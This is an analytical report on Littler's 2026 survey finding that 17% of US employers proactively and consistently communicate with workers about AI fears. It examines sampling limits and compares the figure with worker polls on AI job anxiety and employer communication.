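# Littler's 2026 survey on whether US employers talk to workers about their AI fears

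## What did the survey find?

In 2026 Littler Mendelson, a large US law firm that represents employers, asked in-house lawyers, human resources professionals and business executives how AI was affecting their organizations' relations with workers. Seventeen percent said their organizations communicated proactively and consistently with employees concerned about AI's consequences. Nine percent called their organizations "very prepared" for the labor and employee relations issues that adopting AI may cause.

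The results appeared in Littler's 2026 Labor Survey Report, the second edition of a survey the firm began in 2025. Littler (2026) had the report online by September 29, and trade magazines covered it from October 2. According to Carolino's (2026) Canadian Lawyer article, *Less than a fifth of US employers proactively talk to workers*, 665 people took part, from organizations with and without unions. Ninety-three percent were based in the US, and the rest worked elsewhere for organizations with US operations. In that sample, 17% is about 113 people and 9% is about 60. Littler surveyed managers and their advisers, so the results are employers' accounts of their own conduct.

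### Littler and its field

In a September 2026 press release, Littler (2026) called itself the world's largest employment and labor law practice representing management. It has more than 1,800 labor and employment lawyers worldwide, according to Littler's *AI Trailed DEI, Immigration In Terms Of 2025 Compliance Impact, Employers Say* (2026). The firm does not represent workers or unions, and it has a commercial interest in the subject of the survey. About three weeks after the first press coverage, Littler (2026) announced partnerships with Legora and Epiq, two legal technology and service companies, to help employers handle workforce changes that come with AI.

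The survey covers labor relations, which are an employer's dealings with its workers as a group, including its dealings with unions and its responses to attempts to form one. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main US law on private-sector unions. The board lacked a quorum, the minimum membership it needs to decide cases, for part of the preceding period, but Littler noted in September that it has one again.

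Union organizing is the effort by workers or a union to win the right to represent a workforce. It often begins with workers signing authorization cards, which say they want a union to represent them. Once at least 30% of the workers concerned have signed, the union can petition the NLRB for an election. If most of those voting choose the union, the employer must negotiate with it over pay, hours and working conditions, which is called collective bargaining. Unions won 1,518 of the 1,938 NLRB elections held in 2024, or 78%, according to Bloomberg Law figures cited by Littler (2025) in the first edition of the labor survey.

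In that first edition, a quarter of respondents whose workplaces were not fully unionized reported union organizing activity in the previous two years, and the share was 64% among employers with more than 10,000 workers. Even so, unions represented only about 6% of private-sector wage earners. Most American workers have no union to question management about AI on their behalf, so what they learn about their employer's plans depends largely on what managers choose to tell them.

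Employers try to reach workers directly through employee engagement programs, which aim to keep workers committed and let them be heard. In 2025, 77% of Littler's respondents had recognition or reward programs, 72% trained managers or supervisors, 66% surveyed their employees and 62% held town hall meetings or leadership forums. Only 40% had what Littler called employee voice programs, which are forums where employees can share opinions, ideas and concerns. The firm recommends engagement programs partly because it believes workers who feel valued and heard are less likely to unionize.

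### What employers expect from AI

In the 2026 survey, 67% of respondents expected the growing use of AI to change job responsibilities, 42% expected it to redistribute work across teams, and 30% expected it to reduce the number of entry-level positions. Most of these employers therefore foresee changes that their workers will notice, and many workers will keep their jobs but see their duties change. A reduction in entry-level positions would mostly affect people the employer has not hired yet, whom internal communication cannot reach, although current junior staff may reasonably wonder what it means for them.

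Fifty-eight percent of respondents said that job displacement and workforce reductions had come up in union discussions or collective bargaining, and 56% said the same of changes to job responsibilities or productivity expectations. An employer may raise its productivity expectations, the amount of work it requires, when it gives workers an AI tool. Carolino does not specify who answered the question about unions, but presumably only employers that deal with a union did, a smaller group than the full 665.

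The two-point difference between these answers is too small to mean much, but unionized workforces seem to want to hear about both subjects. An employer that tells its staff only how their tasks will change would leave out a topic that a majority of these respondents had already faced in bargaining.

Eighty-seven percent of respondents believed unions would use employees' concerns about AI replacing or altering jobs to spur interest in organizing in the coming year. In the 2025 survey, 7% of employers without recent organizing activity picked AI integration from a list of factors likely to make their employees consider a union. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 question was about workers' motives and the 2026 question was about what unions would do. A manager could believe that unions will campaign on AI and also that workers will care more about pay or schedules.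 Employers have probably become more alert to AI as a union issue, but the jump from 7% to 87% overstates the change.

Carolino reports that among organizations with unionized workforces, "43" used AI in collective bargaining negotiations. The figure has no percent sign. Nearly every other result in the article is a percentage, so it probably means 43%, but it could be a count of organizations.

### Talking about AI compared with other efforts

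Ninety-six percent of employers said they were working on employee engagement, the same share as in the 2025 survey, so a general lack of interest in employees' views does not explain the low figure for communication about AI. In 2026, 64% of the engagement efforts included forums for employees to give feedback, 62% aimed to improve workplace culture, and 61% trained managers to identify and address concerns.

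If the 64% refers only to the employers working on engagement, then about 61% of all respondents offered feedback forums. At most 17% of all respondents reported proactive and consistent communication with employees worried about AI, so at least 44% offered forums without reporting such communication. The real share is higher unless all the employers in the 17% also had a forum.

These two answers are compatible because a feedback forum gives workers a channel but relies on them to raise problems, while proactive communication requires the employer to speak first. A worker who fears that AI will take her job may hesitate to say so in front of the people who will decide whether it does. An employer that communicates proactively has to tell workers about its plans, including what it has not yet decided. Manager training falls between the two. A supervisor trained to spot concerns may notice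 that a team is anxious about a new AI tool, but can only say something useful if senior management has explained what the tool is for.

Only 29 percent of employers reported analyzing metrics to measure and maintain the effectiveness of their engagement efforts. The rest may have a good informal sense of what their employees think, but they have little systematic evidence on whether the forums and training reach people who are worried about AI.

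Planning for AI is also patchy. Some respondents' organizations have a labor relations strategy, a plan for how to deal with the workforce and with actual or potential unions. The components that they reported to Littler, as Carolino lists them, were:

| Component of the labor relations strategy | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Employee engagement | 80% |
| Legal compliance | 79% |
| Manager and supervisor training | 74% |
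| Business and operational changes with workforce impacts | 47% |
| Communications and media strategy | 42% |
| AI strategy | 32% |

AI comes last, well behind engagement and training. The 32% could understate how many employers have thought about AI, since some may deal with it under "business and operational changes", but fewer than half included even that broader category. Among organizations with unionized employees, 85% had a collective bargaining strategy and 37% had a plan for keeping operations going during a strike or work stoppage.

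AI may be absent partly because many of the labor relations strategies are old. Only 29% of respondents with a strategy had updated it since the beginning of 2025. Many of the others presumably date from 2024 or earlier, when fewer employers would have thought of AI as a labor relations matter. Over the same period, some respondents saw their employees become more vocal or disruptive, 30% on social media and 24% in public forums. Carolino does not connect those complaints to AI, and they may have been about other things.

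The widest gap is between what employers expect from unions and what they do themselves. Eighty-seven percent expected unions to take up workers' fears about AI, while 17% reported talking to workers about those fears proactively and consistently. At most 17% can be in both groups, so at least about 70% of respondents expected unions to raise the subject but did not report raising it regularly themselves. By the same reasoning, at least about half of all respondents expected AI to change job responsibilities but did not report this kind of communication. Some of these employers may still answer workers' questions about AI when they come up, or may have held a single meeting about it.

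A similar caution applies to the 9%. It is low, but respondents to Littler's surveys seldom choose "very prepared", the top of the scale, even on subjects that employers have had decades to get used to. In the 2025 edition, the share of employers without unionized workers who felt very prepared to respond to union organizing was also 9%. Another 54% of those employers felt somewhat or moderately prepared, and 36% felt not prepared at all. Among employers with unionized workers, 18% felt very prepared for strikes and other aggressive bargaining tactics.

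### How Littler interprets the results

When Littler announced the report, Jonathan Levine, who co-chairs the firm's labor management relations practice group, said some employers make the mistake of treating AI "as an IT project when it's really a workplace change project". An IT project typically has a budget, a vendor and a launch date, and staff receive instructions on how to use the software. An employer that treats the same software as a workplace change has to work out whose duties will change, what it will expect of those people afterwards and who will tell them.

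The survey results are consistent with Levine's remark but don't establish it. Two thirds of respondents expected job responsibilities to change, while only a third of those with a labor relations strategy had included AI in it. This could be because technology departments are introducing AI without much involvement from the people who handle labor relations, or because HR departments are planning for AI in documents that nobody labels a labor relations strategy.

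Levine's co-chair, Brooke Niedecken, urged employers to treat labor relations like any other critical business risk and to invest in planning for union activity and workforce disruption before they come under pressure. Much of Littler's advice follows this reasoning. In 2025 Littler warned that mistrust and a lack of engagement could make workers curious about unions, and suggested that employers were underestimating that curiosity. Eighty-five percent of respondents without unionized employees thought that fewer than 30% of their workers would sign an authorization card if an organizing drive were held that day.

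Littler values communication about AI in large part because it lowers the chance of a union campaign or a labor dispute. A worker might value it for other reasons, such as having time to retrain or look for another job. The same communication can serve both purposes, since a worker who gets a straight answer may be less inclined to seek out a union. But the purposes can also conflict, most obviously when the employer plans to cut jobs. An employer focused on avoiding union campaigns and disputes might then prefer to say little, even though the worker would gain the most from hearing about the cuts early.

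Niedecken cautioned in 2025 that companies often run employee voice programs poorly, and that the programs create new risks when employers fail to address the concerns they hear. In Niedecken's view, the better programs give employees several forums and encourage leaders to follow through. By that reasoning, an employer that holds a meeting to hear workers' fears about AI and then does nothing could end up worse off than before.

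In its summary of the 2026 report, Littler names two things that can hold employers back from engaging with their workers: "regulatory whiplash" and pressure to control costs in the short term. By whiplash it presumably means rapid reversals in the rules that employers must follow. This explanation covers engagement work in general, and it fits a little awkwardly with the finding that nearly all employers were doing some. If cost and regulation were the main obstacles, one might expect them to hold back feedback forums and manager training as well as conversations about AI.

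The trade press mostly repeated Littler's message. *Littler Survey* (Smith, 2026), in the manufacturing magazine IndustryWeek, highlighted consistent communication, planning for union activity and attention to employees' concerns about AI. Some headlines went further than the results. *AI is fueling union interest, but only 9% of orgs are ready* (Colletta, 2026), in the trade publication HR Executive, counts every organization below "very prepared" as unready. It also ties the 9% to union interest, although respondents were rating their readiness for AI-related labor and employee relations issues in general. The headline in Canadian Lawyer shortened "proactive and consistent communication" to proactive talk, omitting consistency, and presented 17% of Littler's respondents as less than a fifth of US employers.

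## How far can the 17% figure be trusted?

The 17% figure reasonably summarizes what 665 people told Littler about their own organizations, but it is much weaker evidence about US employers in general because the respondents were not a random selection of them. Canadian Lawyer's headline, that less than a fifth of US employers proactively talk to workers who fear AI, may well be true if "talk" means regular communication that the employer starts. But many of the other 83% may talk to their workers about AI in some lesser way.

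### Who answered

Littler counted individuals rather than employers. Each respondent described one organization, so the share of respondents matches the share of organizations only if they all came from different ones. Littler's method page for the 2025 edition does not mention a limit of one response per organization. Several people at a large company, such as the general counsel, the head of HR and in-house lawyers, could have filled in the survey. Trade headlines still described the results in terms of US employers and "orgs".

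About 47 respondents (7%) were based outside the US, and they make little difference to the 17% figure. About 113 people reported proactive and consistent communication. If all of them were based in the US, the share among the 618 US-based respondents would be 18.3%. If 30% of the non-US respondents had reported it, the US share would be 16%.

Carolino reports the respondents' professions and locations. The 2025 edition is the best guide to the rest of the method, although Littler may have changed its approach since. In both years, 93% of respondents were based in the US, which is weak evidence that Littler found them in a similar way.

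In June and July 2025, 772 people completed the first edition of the survey online. Of these, 58% worked in HR, many of them as heads of HR, and 32% were lawyers. The rest were other executives and business professionals. Sixty-three percent were at organizations with no unionized employees, and nearly all the others were at organizations with both union and non-union staff. The most common industries were healthcare (15%), manufacturing (12%), and retail and hospitality (11%).

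The 2025 method page does not explain how Littler recruited these people. The firm may have invited its clients and newsletter readers, or paid a market research company for a panel of professionals. Employers that already follow a labor law firm probably take labor relations more seriously than most, and people who finish a survey on the subject tend to be interested in it. Both would push the 17% up. But some employers seek out a labor law firm because relations with their workers are already bad, and they may communicate less than average.

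The mix of professions matters too. In 2025, 51% of the lawyers but only 38% of the HR staff at employers with unionized workers said their organizations had a contingency plan for strikes or other disruption. Littler took this as a sign that legal and HR departments were poorly aligned. Another possible explanation is that the lawyers worked for larger organizations, which are more likely to have both a legal department and a contingency plan. Either way, a sample with more lawyers would have produced a different total. Answers about whether communication is "consistent" could differ even more between departments, because they are partly a matter of opinion, whereas the existence of a plan is a matter of fact.

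### Sampling error and selection

Even if Littler had drawn its 665 respondents at random, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.9 percentage points, giving a range of 14.1% to 19.9% around the 17% figure. That would only just support the words "less than a fifth". The margin is 1.96 times the standard error, which measures how much a percentage varies by chance from sample to sample. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of respondents, which here is about 1.46 points.

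The calculation depends on random selection. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), a probability sample starts from a list covering all or almost all of the population, and researchers choose people from it at random. In a non-probability sample, people opt in or are recruited through channels such as social media and personal networks. Littler's survey appears to use a non-probability sample, since the 2025 method page mentions neither a list nor random selection.

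Pollsters disagree about whether to publish a margin of error for such a sample. Langer (2026), speaking at AAPOR's national conference in May, quoted the association's statement that the practice is "misleading" for opt-in samples. AAPOR's earlier guidance on non-probability surveys (2016) was more permissive, listing four common ways to estimate their precision, including the simple formula used above. Littler's 2025 method page gives no margin of error, but it does give the survey dates and the number of respondents, which AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) asks researchers to disclose.

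The margin of error leaves out bias, which is probably the larger problem. Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out that the usual margin for election polls covers only sampling error. They recommend a total margin of error based on the maximum mean square error, which adds the square of any bias to the sampling variance. If the way Littler found its respondents moved the result 5 points away from the truth, the combined error would be the square root of 1.46² + 5², or about 5.2 points. Surveying four times as many people as the 665 who took part would only reduce it to about 5.1, because a larger sample found in the same way would have the same bias.

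Researchers can try to correct the skew by weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample looks more like the population. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, cautions that weighting a non-probability sample produces unbiased estimates only under strong assumptions. Littler's 2025 method page does not mention weighting, so its percentages are presumably unweighted.

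### Large and small employers

Employer size is the characteristic most likely to distort the 17% figure, because large organizations do more of almost everything Littler asked about in 2025. Sixty-one percent of employers with more than 10,000 employees had updated their labor relations strategies in the previous two years, compared with 38% of all respondents. The shares for employee voice programs were 53% and 40%.

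An invented example shows how this could affect the 17%. In the 2025 labor survey, 17% of respondents came from organizations with more than 10,000 employees. If that share was the same in 2026, and 30% of these employers communicated proactively and consistently about AI while 14.3% of the others did, the total would be 0.17 × 30% + 0.83 × 14.3%, or about 17%.

Among all US firms, however, the share would be close to 14%, because very few firms are that large. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million US firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2023. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small businesses contributed 55 percent of the total net job creation* (2024), 99% of firms had fewer than 250 employees. Even if all larger firms communicated at the 30% rate, the national share would be about 14.5%.

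Littler's samples also differ a good deal from one another. Littler (2026) surveyed 306 people in January and February for its Workplace Policy Institute, the firm's public policy arm. Littler (2026) surveyed 303 more in March for its Annual Employer Survey. Both samples contained a far greater share of very large organizations than the 2025 labor survey:

| Number of employees | 2025 labor survey | Policy institute survey, early 2026 | Annual Employer Survey, March 2026 |
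|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 17% | 34% | 41% |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 9% | 10% | 14% |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| 101 to 500 | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| 1 to 100 | 16% | 6% | 5% |

If employers behaved as in the invented example, the total would be about 20% in a sample with the policy institute survey's mix and about 21% in one with the Annual Employer Survey's mix. With the second sample, the trade press could have reported that more than a fifth of employers talk to their workers about AI, even though no employer had changed its behavior.

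The 17% figure could also be too low for US firms as a whole. Suppose instead that 30% of employers with 100 or fewer workers communicated proactively and consistently, and 14.5% of larger ones did. With 16% of the sample from these small employers, the total would again be 17%. But since the great majority of US firms are this small, the share among all firms would be nearly 30%. Small employers could be ahead in this way because the owner of a 12-person business may talk to everyone about a new AI tool before buying it, without having anything that Littler would call an engagement program. Littler's 2025 results make it likely that large employers have more formal programs, but they don't show that large employers talk to their workers more.

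The share of workers whose employers communicate about AI may also matter more than the share of firms that do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that firms with 249 or fewer employees employed an average of 46% of the covered workforce over the ten years to 2023, so more than half of workers were at the 1% of firms above that size. Estimating how many workers hear about AI from their employer would mean weighting each employer by its number of staff. In the earlier example, very large employers communicate more. If they employed 30% of all workers, about 19% of workers would have an employer that communicates proactively and consistently, compared with 14% of firms. Littler's 2025 sample, in which 60% of respondents came from organizations with more than 500 employees, is closer to the distribution of workers than to that of firms. The 17% figure is therefore easier to defend as a rough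 guess at the share of workers whose employers would claim to communicate this way than as a share of US employers.

### What "proactive and consistent" leaves out

The 17% includes only respondents who reported communication that was both proactive and consistent. That should exclude an employer that raises the subject of AI only once, at an annual meeting, and one that answers every question about AI promptly and honestly but waits for workers to ask. Workers at both might still say that management had talked to them about AI.

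"Consistent" is also ambiguous. It could mean that communication happens regularly, or that the whole organization gets the same message. For example, a hospital group's IT division might hold monthly briefings on AI while its nurses hear nothing. One manager there could call the communication consistent because it happens every month, and another could disagree because most of the staff are left out.

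Some of the 83% may have had no occasion for this kind of communication. The question was about employees who are worried about AI, and a respondent who knows of none could reasonably not claim to communicate with them. Other employers have little planned for AI. In the March 2026 Annual Employer Survey, 37% of respondents said their organizations had reassessed job responsibilities because of AI or were doing so, and another 37% said they were considering it, which leaves 26% who reported neither. If the same were true of the 2026 labor survey, and all the employers that communicate proactively and consistently were among the other 74%, then up to 23% of employers making or considering changes would be communicating this way. But workers can worry about AI even when their employer has no plans for it, and the employer could tell them so.

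Respondents may also not know how much their companies talk to workers about AI fears. An in-house lawyer at a company with 10,000 employees can describe its official announcements, but may have no idea what supervisors tell their teams. If the company leaves these conversations to supervisors, the lawyer might report no consistent communication even though many of them are taking place.

The question's format would also affect the result. Carolino paraphrases the answer that 17% gave, which leaves the format unclear because Littler's surveys use more than one. In some questions respondents choose a point on a scale, such as "very prepared", and in others they select every item on a list that applies. If this question used a scale, the other 83% chose a different description of their communication, which might be quite favorable. If it used a list, they just didn't select this item.

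For these reasons, 17% is best understood as a minimum for the share of respondents who would say their organizations had discussed AI with workers at all. The actual share is almost certainly higher. The share who would call their communication proactive, if they didn't also have to call it consistent, could easily be above 20%.

### Self-assessment and Littler's interest

The respondents were grading their own organizations, and often their own work. If the 2026 sample resembled the 2025 one, more than half of them were in HR, the department that usually handles communication with employees. Most people prefer to think they do their job well, and a senior manager who has approved a series of announcements may count them as consistent communication whether or not anyone read them. This kind of bias would mean the true figure is lower than 17%. The obvious check would be to ask workers, which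 Littler did not do.

Littler has a commercial interest in a low figure. The firm sells training for managers and HR staff, toolkits of policies and forms, and legal advice on all of these subjects, and employers who believe they are unprepared are more likely to buy. Without falsifying results, a survey writer can set a demanding top category, which few respondents will choose, and then publicize how few chose it. In its 2025 executive summary, Littler stressed the "only 9%" who felt very prepared for union organizing, and rounded the 36% who were not prepared at all up to "nearly 40%".

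But Littler also has some interest in the opposite direction, because its policy institute lobbies for employers. Unions and politicians who want to regulate AI at work could use a finding that few employers talk to workers about their fears, so a firm concerned only with its clients' public image would have had some reason to leave it out.

More importantly, the respondents did not share Littler's interest in the result. They had no evident reason to understate their own efforts, and professional pride gave them a reason to overstate them. An HR manager who wanted a larger budget might exaggerate a problem, but would gain little by doing so in a law firm's survey. The respondents had a motive to claim good communication and most didn't, so their answers deserve some weight. Littler's interest is a good reason to distrust the emphasis and the choice of categories, but a much weaker reason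 to doubt that about 113 of the 665 respondents gave this answer.

### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The two editions of the labor survey can't show whether employers are talking to workers about AI more than they used to, because Littler did not ask about this in 2025 and the 17% therefore has no earlier figure to compare it with. The 9% can't be compared with the 2025 figure that seems to match it either, because the 2025 question was about union organizing rather than AI.

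Some other results from 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable. The share that had recently updated a labor relations strategy fell from 38% to 29%, but the 2026 percentage covers only respondents whose organizations had a strategy, and only updates since the beginning of 2025, a shorter period. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that employers had become less active. The apparent improvement from 40% with employee voice programs in 2025 to 64% with feedback forums in 2026 is just as doubtful. A manager could count a town hall meeting as a feedback forum, whereas in 2025 Littler listed town halls separately from voice programs.

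Even if Littler asked identical questions each year, the samples would differ, and a modest change in the share of respondents from very large organizations could move a result by a point or two. If Littler repeats the question about AI communication in 2027 with a sample of the same size, a change of less than about four points could be due to chance, even if both samples were random. Littler could measure a trend with more confidence by surveying the same organizations each year, or at least by publishing results by employer size.

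## What do workers fear, and what do they say they are told?

Surveys of workers by other pollsters offer a partial check on what employers told Littler. They suggest that roughly a quarter of American workers worry about losing their own jobs to technology, and about the same share feel sure their employer has communicated a clear plan for AI. These results are consistent with the 17% figure, but none of these pollsters asked workers quite the same question Littler asked employers.

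### Fear of losing one's job

The polling organization Gallup has the longest series of results. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from 2025. The share was 13% when Gallup first asked in 2017, stayed between 15% and 17% until 2021, and reached 22% in 2023.

Gallup phoned a random sample of 1,200 adults from August 3 to 24, of whom 507 had jobs (Gallup, 2026). Interviewers presumably still use the wording from an earlier questionnaire (Gallup, 2023), asking workers whether they are worried about each of several things "happening to you, personally, in the near future", including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology". The question doesn't mention AI, so a warehouse worker who worries about robots would also count.

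The margin of error for workers is at most 6 points. It is about 5.3 points for the 27% figure and, if the 2025 sample was similar, about 4.8 points for the 20% figure. The margin on the change between them is therefore about 7 points (the square root of 5.3² + 4.8²). Chance could only just explain the 7-point rise over the past year, and it could not plausibly explain the doubling since 2017.

Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Russian state news agency's account of the same poll, reports that 33% of workers feared cuts to their benefits and 24% feared a layoff. More workers, 31%, feared a layoff in 2009, when few people were thinking about AI.

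Gallup got a lower figure when it asked employees how likely they were to lose their jobs. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 18% of 23,717 US employees surveyed from February 4 to 19 thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23% at organizations that had adopted AI, where 41% of employees worked, which implies about 15% among everyone else. Employees at the adopting organizations were also more likely to say that their employer was letting people go (23% against 16%) and that it was hiring (34% against 28%). Workers at these organizations had more staffing changes to be nervous about, whether or not AI caused any of the cuts.

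Very few workers are convinced that AI will take their job. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covered a random sample of 1,533 Americans who had jobs or were loosely attached to the workforce, from June 11 to 16. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned it. Ipsos asked the 1,309 people with jobs which of five statements came closest to their view of how AI would affect their own job, and 6% chose "AI will replace my job".

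### Fears about duties, skills and entry-level jobs

Many more workers in the Ipsos survey expected their job to get worse because of AI than expected to lose it. Twelve percent thought AI would make some tasks harder, and another 12% thought it would make their job less fulfilling or satisfying. Thirty-four percent expected AI to improve their job by helping with some tasks, and another 34% expected no effect.

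An employer that promised not to replace anyone with AI would therefore reassure the 6% but not the 24% who expected to keep a worse job. Most of Littler's respondents also expected duties to change. In October 2026, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported that US adults in general, not just those with jobs, fear AI will hollow out the meaning of work.

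*Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026) describes a survey by the testing organization ETS and The Harris Poll in which 58% of workers feared becoming obsolete because they lacked needed skills. Sixty-eight percent said the cost of learning new skills was difficult to cover, and 63% struggled to find the time. Skills can go out of date for reasons other than AI, so the survey only partly measures worry about AI.

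*Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026), from the workforce nonprofit Jobs for the Future, presents a survey that asked about AI specifically. The research company AudienceNet questioned 3,020 people aged 16 and above between November 28 and December 8, 2025. Forty-seven percent of workers said they needed new skills because of AI's impact, including 29% who needed them within a year. Slightly more than half saw no such need.

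Pollsters have asked less about monitoring, such as the use of AI to track how fast someone works. Neither Gallup's 2023 list of six job worries nor the Ipsos questions included it. The nearest result is in Jobs for the Future's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), a longer account of the same survey, where 45% of respondents cited privacy as a concern about AI and 45% cited job displacement or changes to wages and work. Those who cited privacy could have been thinking of their boss, technology companies or the government.

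The evidence on entry-level jobs is more about what workers have experienced than what they fear. When Jobs for the Future asked how AI had affected people's ability to get a job, 26% said it had made this harder, 28% said easier and 46% said it had made no difference. Among workers with less than a year of experience, 39% said harder. Forty percent of those in their first three years of work had changed their career plans because of AI or were considering it, compared with 19% of workers with more experience.

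### Which workers worry most

Workers' fears differ most clearly by age. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. The 15-point gap is probably too large to be chance, even with only a few hundred people in each group. *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a report on the poll by the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani, adds that worry among the younger group had risen eight points in a year. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found a similar trend in Pew Research Center surveys. Younger workers have more of their careers left, and many are in the junior positions that some of Littler's respondents expected AI to reduce.

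Low-paid workers are also more worried. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 36% of workers with household incomes below $50,000 feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete, compared with 17% of those with $100,000 or more, although the lower-income group included only 80 people. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a similar gap in the 2026 Ipsos survey, in which 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners. In the same survey, 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expected this.

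The pattern by education is less consistent. Gallup's 2023 results imply that 20% of college graduates and about 24% of other workers feared obsolescence. By August 2026, according to Astro Awani, the figures were 29% and 25%, so nearly all of the increase was among graduates. That would make sense if people had begun to see AI as a threat to office work, but the samples are too small to be sure.

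Graduates are also more hopeful about AI. In the Ipsos survey, 46% of workers with a college degree expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. The two results are consistent, since an accountant who finds AI useful every day also sees how much of the job it can do.

*AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reported in October that employees who use AI at work describe gains in speed and creativity, but are more likely to hold good jobs already. The results come from a study of job quality by Gallup, Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) noted that 28% of employees in that study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. Workers who have not used AI at work have to form their expectations from what they hear from the news, friends or their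 employer.

### Why the percentages differ so much

News reports put the share of people worried about AI and jobs at between a quarter and more than three quarters, and some figures fall outside that range. Most of the high figures come from questions that cover more than AI's effect on a worker's own job.

The public relations firm Edelman (2026) reported the highest figure for workers' own jobs. Its October study of trust at work found that 77% of employees globally worried about losing their jobs because of factors such as automation, offshoring, insufficient training or tariffs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. In January, Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) covered a survey of lower-wage workers in which 49% thought they could lose their jobs to AI and 56% thought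 they might have to change jobs because of it.

| Source | Who answered | What they expected or feared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | US workers | AI will replace their own job | 6% |
| Kemp | US employees | AI or automation is likely to eliminate their own job within five years | 18% |
| Saad | US workers | Technology will make their own job obsolete | 27% |
| Axios | Lower-wage workers | They could lose their own job to AI | 49% |
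| Ohio Manufacturers' Association | Workers | They will become obsolete because they lack skills | 58% |
| Ipsos | US workers and some people without jobs | AI will make work worse across the US economy | 67% |
| Edelman | Employees globally | They will lose their own job, for any of several reasons | 77% |
| Gallup | US adults | AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 79% |

People are much more pessimistic about AI's effect on workers in general than on their own jobs. Thirty percent of workers in the Ipsos survey expected AI to replace or worsen their own job, while 67% of all respondents said it would make the worker experience worse in the US economy. Part of this gap comes from the design of the questions. Workers could answer that AI would have no effect on their own job, and a third did, but the question about the economy offered only improvement or deterioration.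 Among workers who chose one of the other statements about their own job, 47% expected a bad effect, which is considerably closer to 67%.

Survey results also depend on how certain a worker must be to answer yes. Someone who puts the chance of losing her job to AI at one in ten could truthfully tell Gallup that she is worried, and could agree that it "could" happen, but she would not call it likely or tell Ipsos that AI will replace her job.

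Edelman's 77% combines several fears, so it includes workers who worry about tariffs or offshoring but not about AI. The share has risen four points since August 2024, but the total doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI. It also covers workers in many countries, so it can't stand in for a US figure. Pessimism about AI and jobs is not confined to the US. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that result from a Pew survey of 37 countries.

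Like Littler, some of the other organizations behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the subject. ETS sells tests and credentials, and Edelman advises companies on communication. The Gallup and Ipsos results are better evidence about American workers because both firms selected people at random and published their question wording. A reasonable estimate from those results is that 18% to 27% of workers seriously fear for their own jobs because of AI or other technology, and perhaps as many again expect their jobs to get worse.

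### What workers say their employers tell them

Jobs for the Future asked workers whether their employer had "consulted you in some way about how AI tools are used in your work". Fifty-six percent said it never had. Another 24% said they were actively involved in discussions, and 19% said their employer had asked for their feedback. Workers with less than a year of experience were the most likely to report no consultation, at 70%.

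Consultation usually means asking for workers' views before making a decision, but here it would also include asking for feedback after buying a tool. On the other hand, many of the 56% may have had little to discuss, since only 38% of workers in the survey said they used AI at work. Given so few users, it is surprising that 24% were actively involved in discussions. Jobs for the Future elsewhere describes this as serving on an AI committee or similar group, but some respondents may have counted an ordinary team meeting.

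Thirty-six percent of workers said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 37%, had received AI training at work, but this is a separate measure, because a worker might have attended a course and still feel unprepared, or have learned enough alone.

Jobs for the Future reports that 31% of workers without four-year degrees had received training, but gives figures of 34% for women in that group and 42% for men. The overall figure can't be lower than both of the others, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or describe a different group. Jobs for the Future weighted its survey results to match the US population, but its press release doesn't say that AudienceNet chose people at random.

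Gallup's question is closer to the kind of communication Littler asked about. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks AI use at work, reports that 26% of US employees in August 2026 said their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI into current practices. Gallup adds that three in four employees report no such plan, but this overstates the result. Gallup's *AI Adoption*, which gives 25% for the second quarter of 2026, shows that the percentage covers only people who "strongly agree", so the three in four would include employees who somewhat agreed that there was a clear plan.

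Only 15% strongly agreed in a 2024 Gallup survey, so employers seem to have become better at explaining their plans. But in August 2026, 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI. Even if everyone who strongly agreed about the plan worked at one of these organizations, almost half of the employees there (23% of all employees) did not strongly agree that their organization had clearly explained how it would use AI.

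Edelman asked about communication in general and compared answers by job level. Seventy-eight percent of executives said management communicated regularly about organizational matters, compared with 55% of associates, Edelman's term for entry-level and other non-managerial staff. The gap was larger on honesty, with 79% of executives and 46% of associates saying management always tells employees the truth.

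Edelman also asked how employees want to learn about major changes at work, of which AI integration was the most common in the past year. Among associates, 71% favored conversations with senior leaders, managers or their team, and 40% wanted one-way information such as emails and internal web pages. Some wanted both. An employer that counts a monthly email about AI as proactive and consistent communication may not be giving most of its staff what they prefer. Employees' preference for conversations doesn't show that conversations work better.

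### Do workers' answers agree with the 17%?

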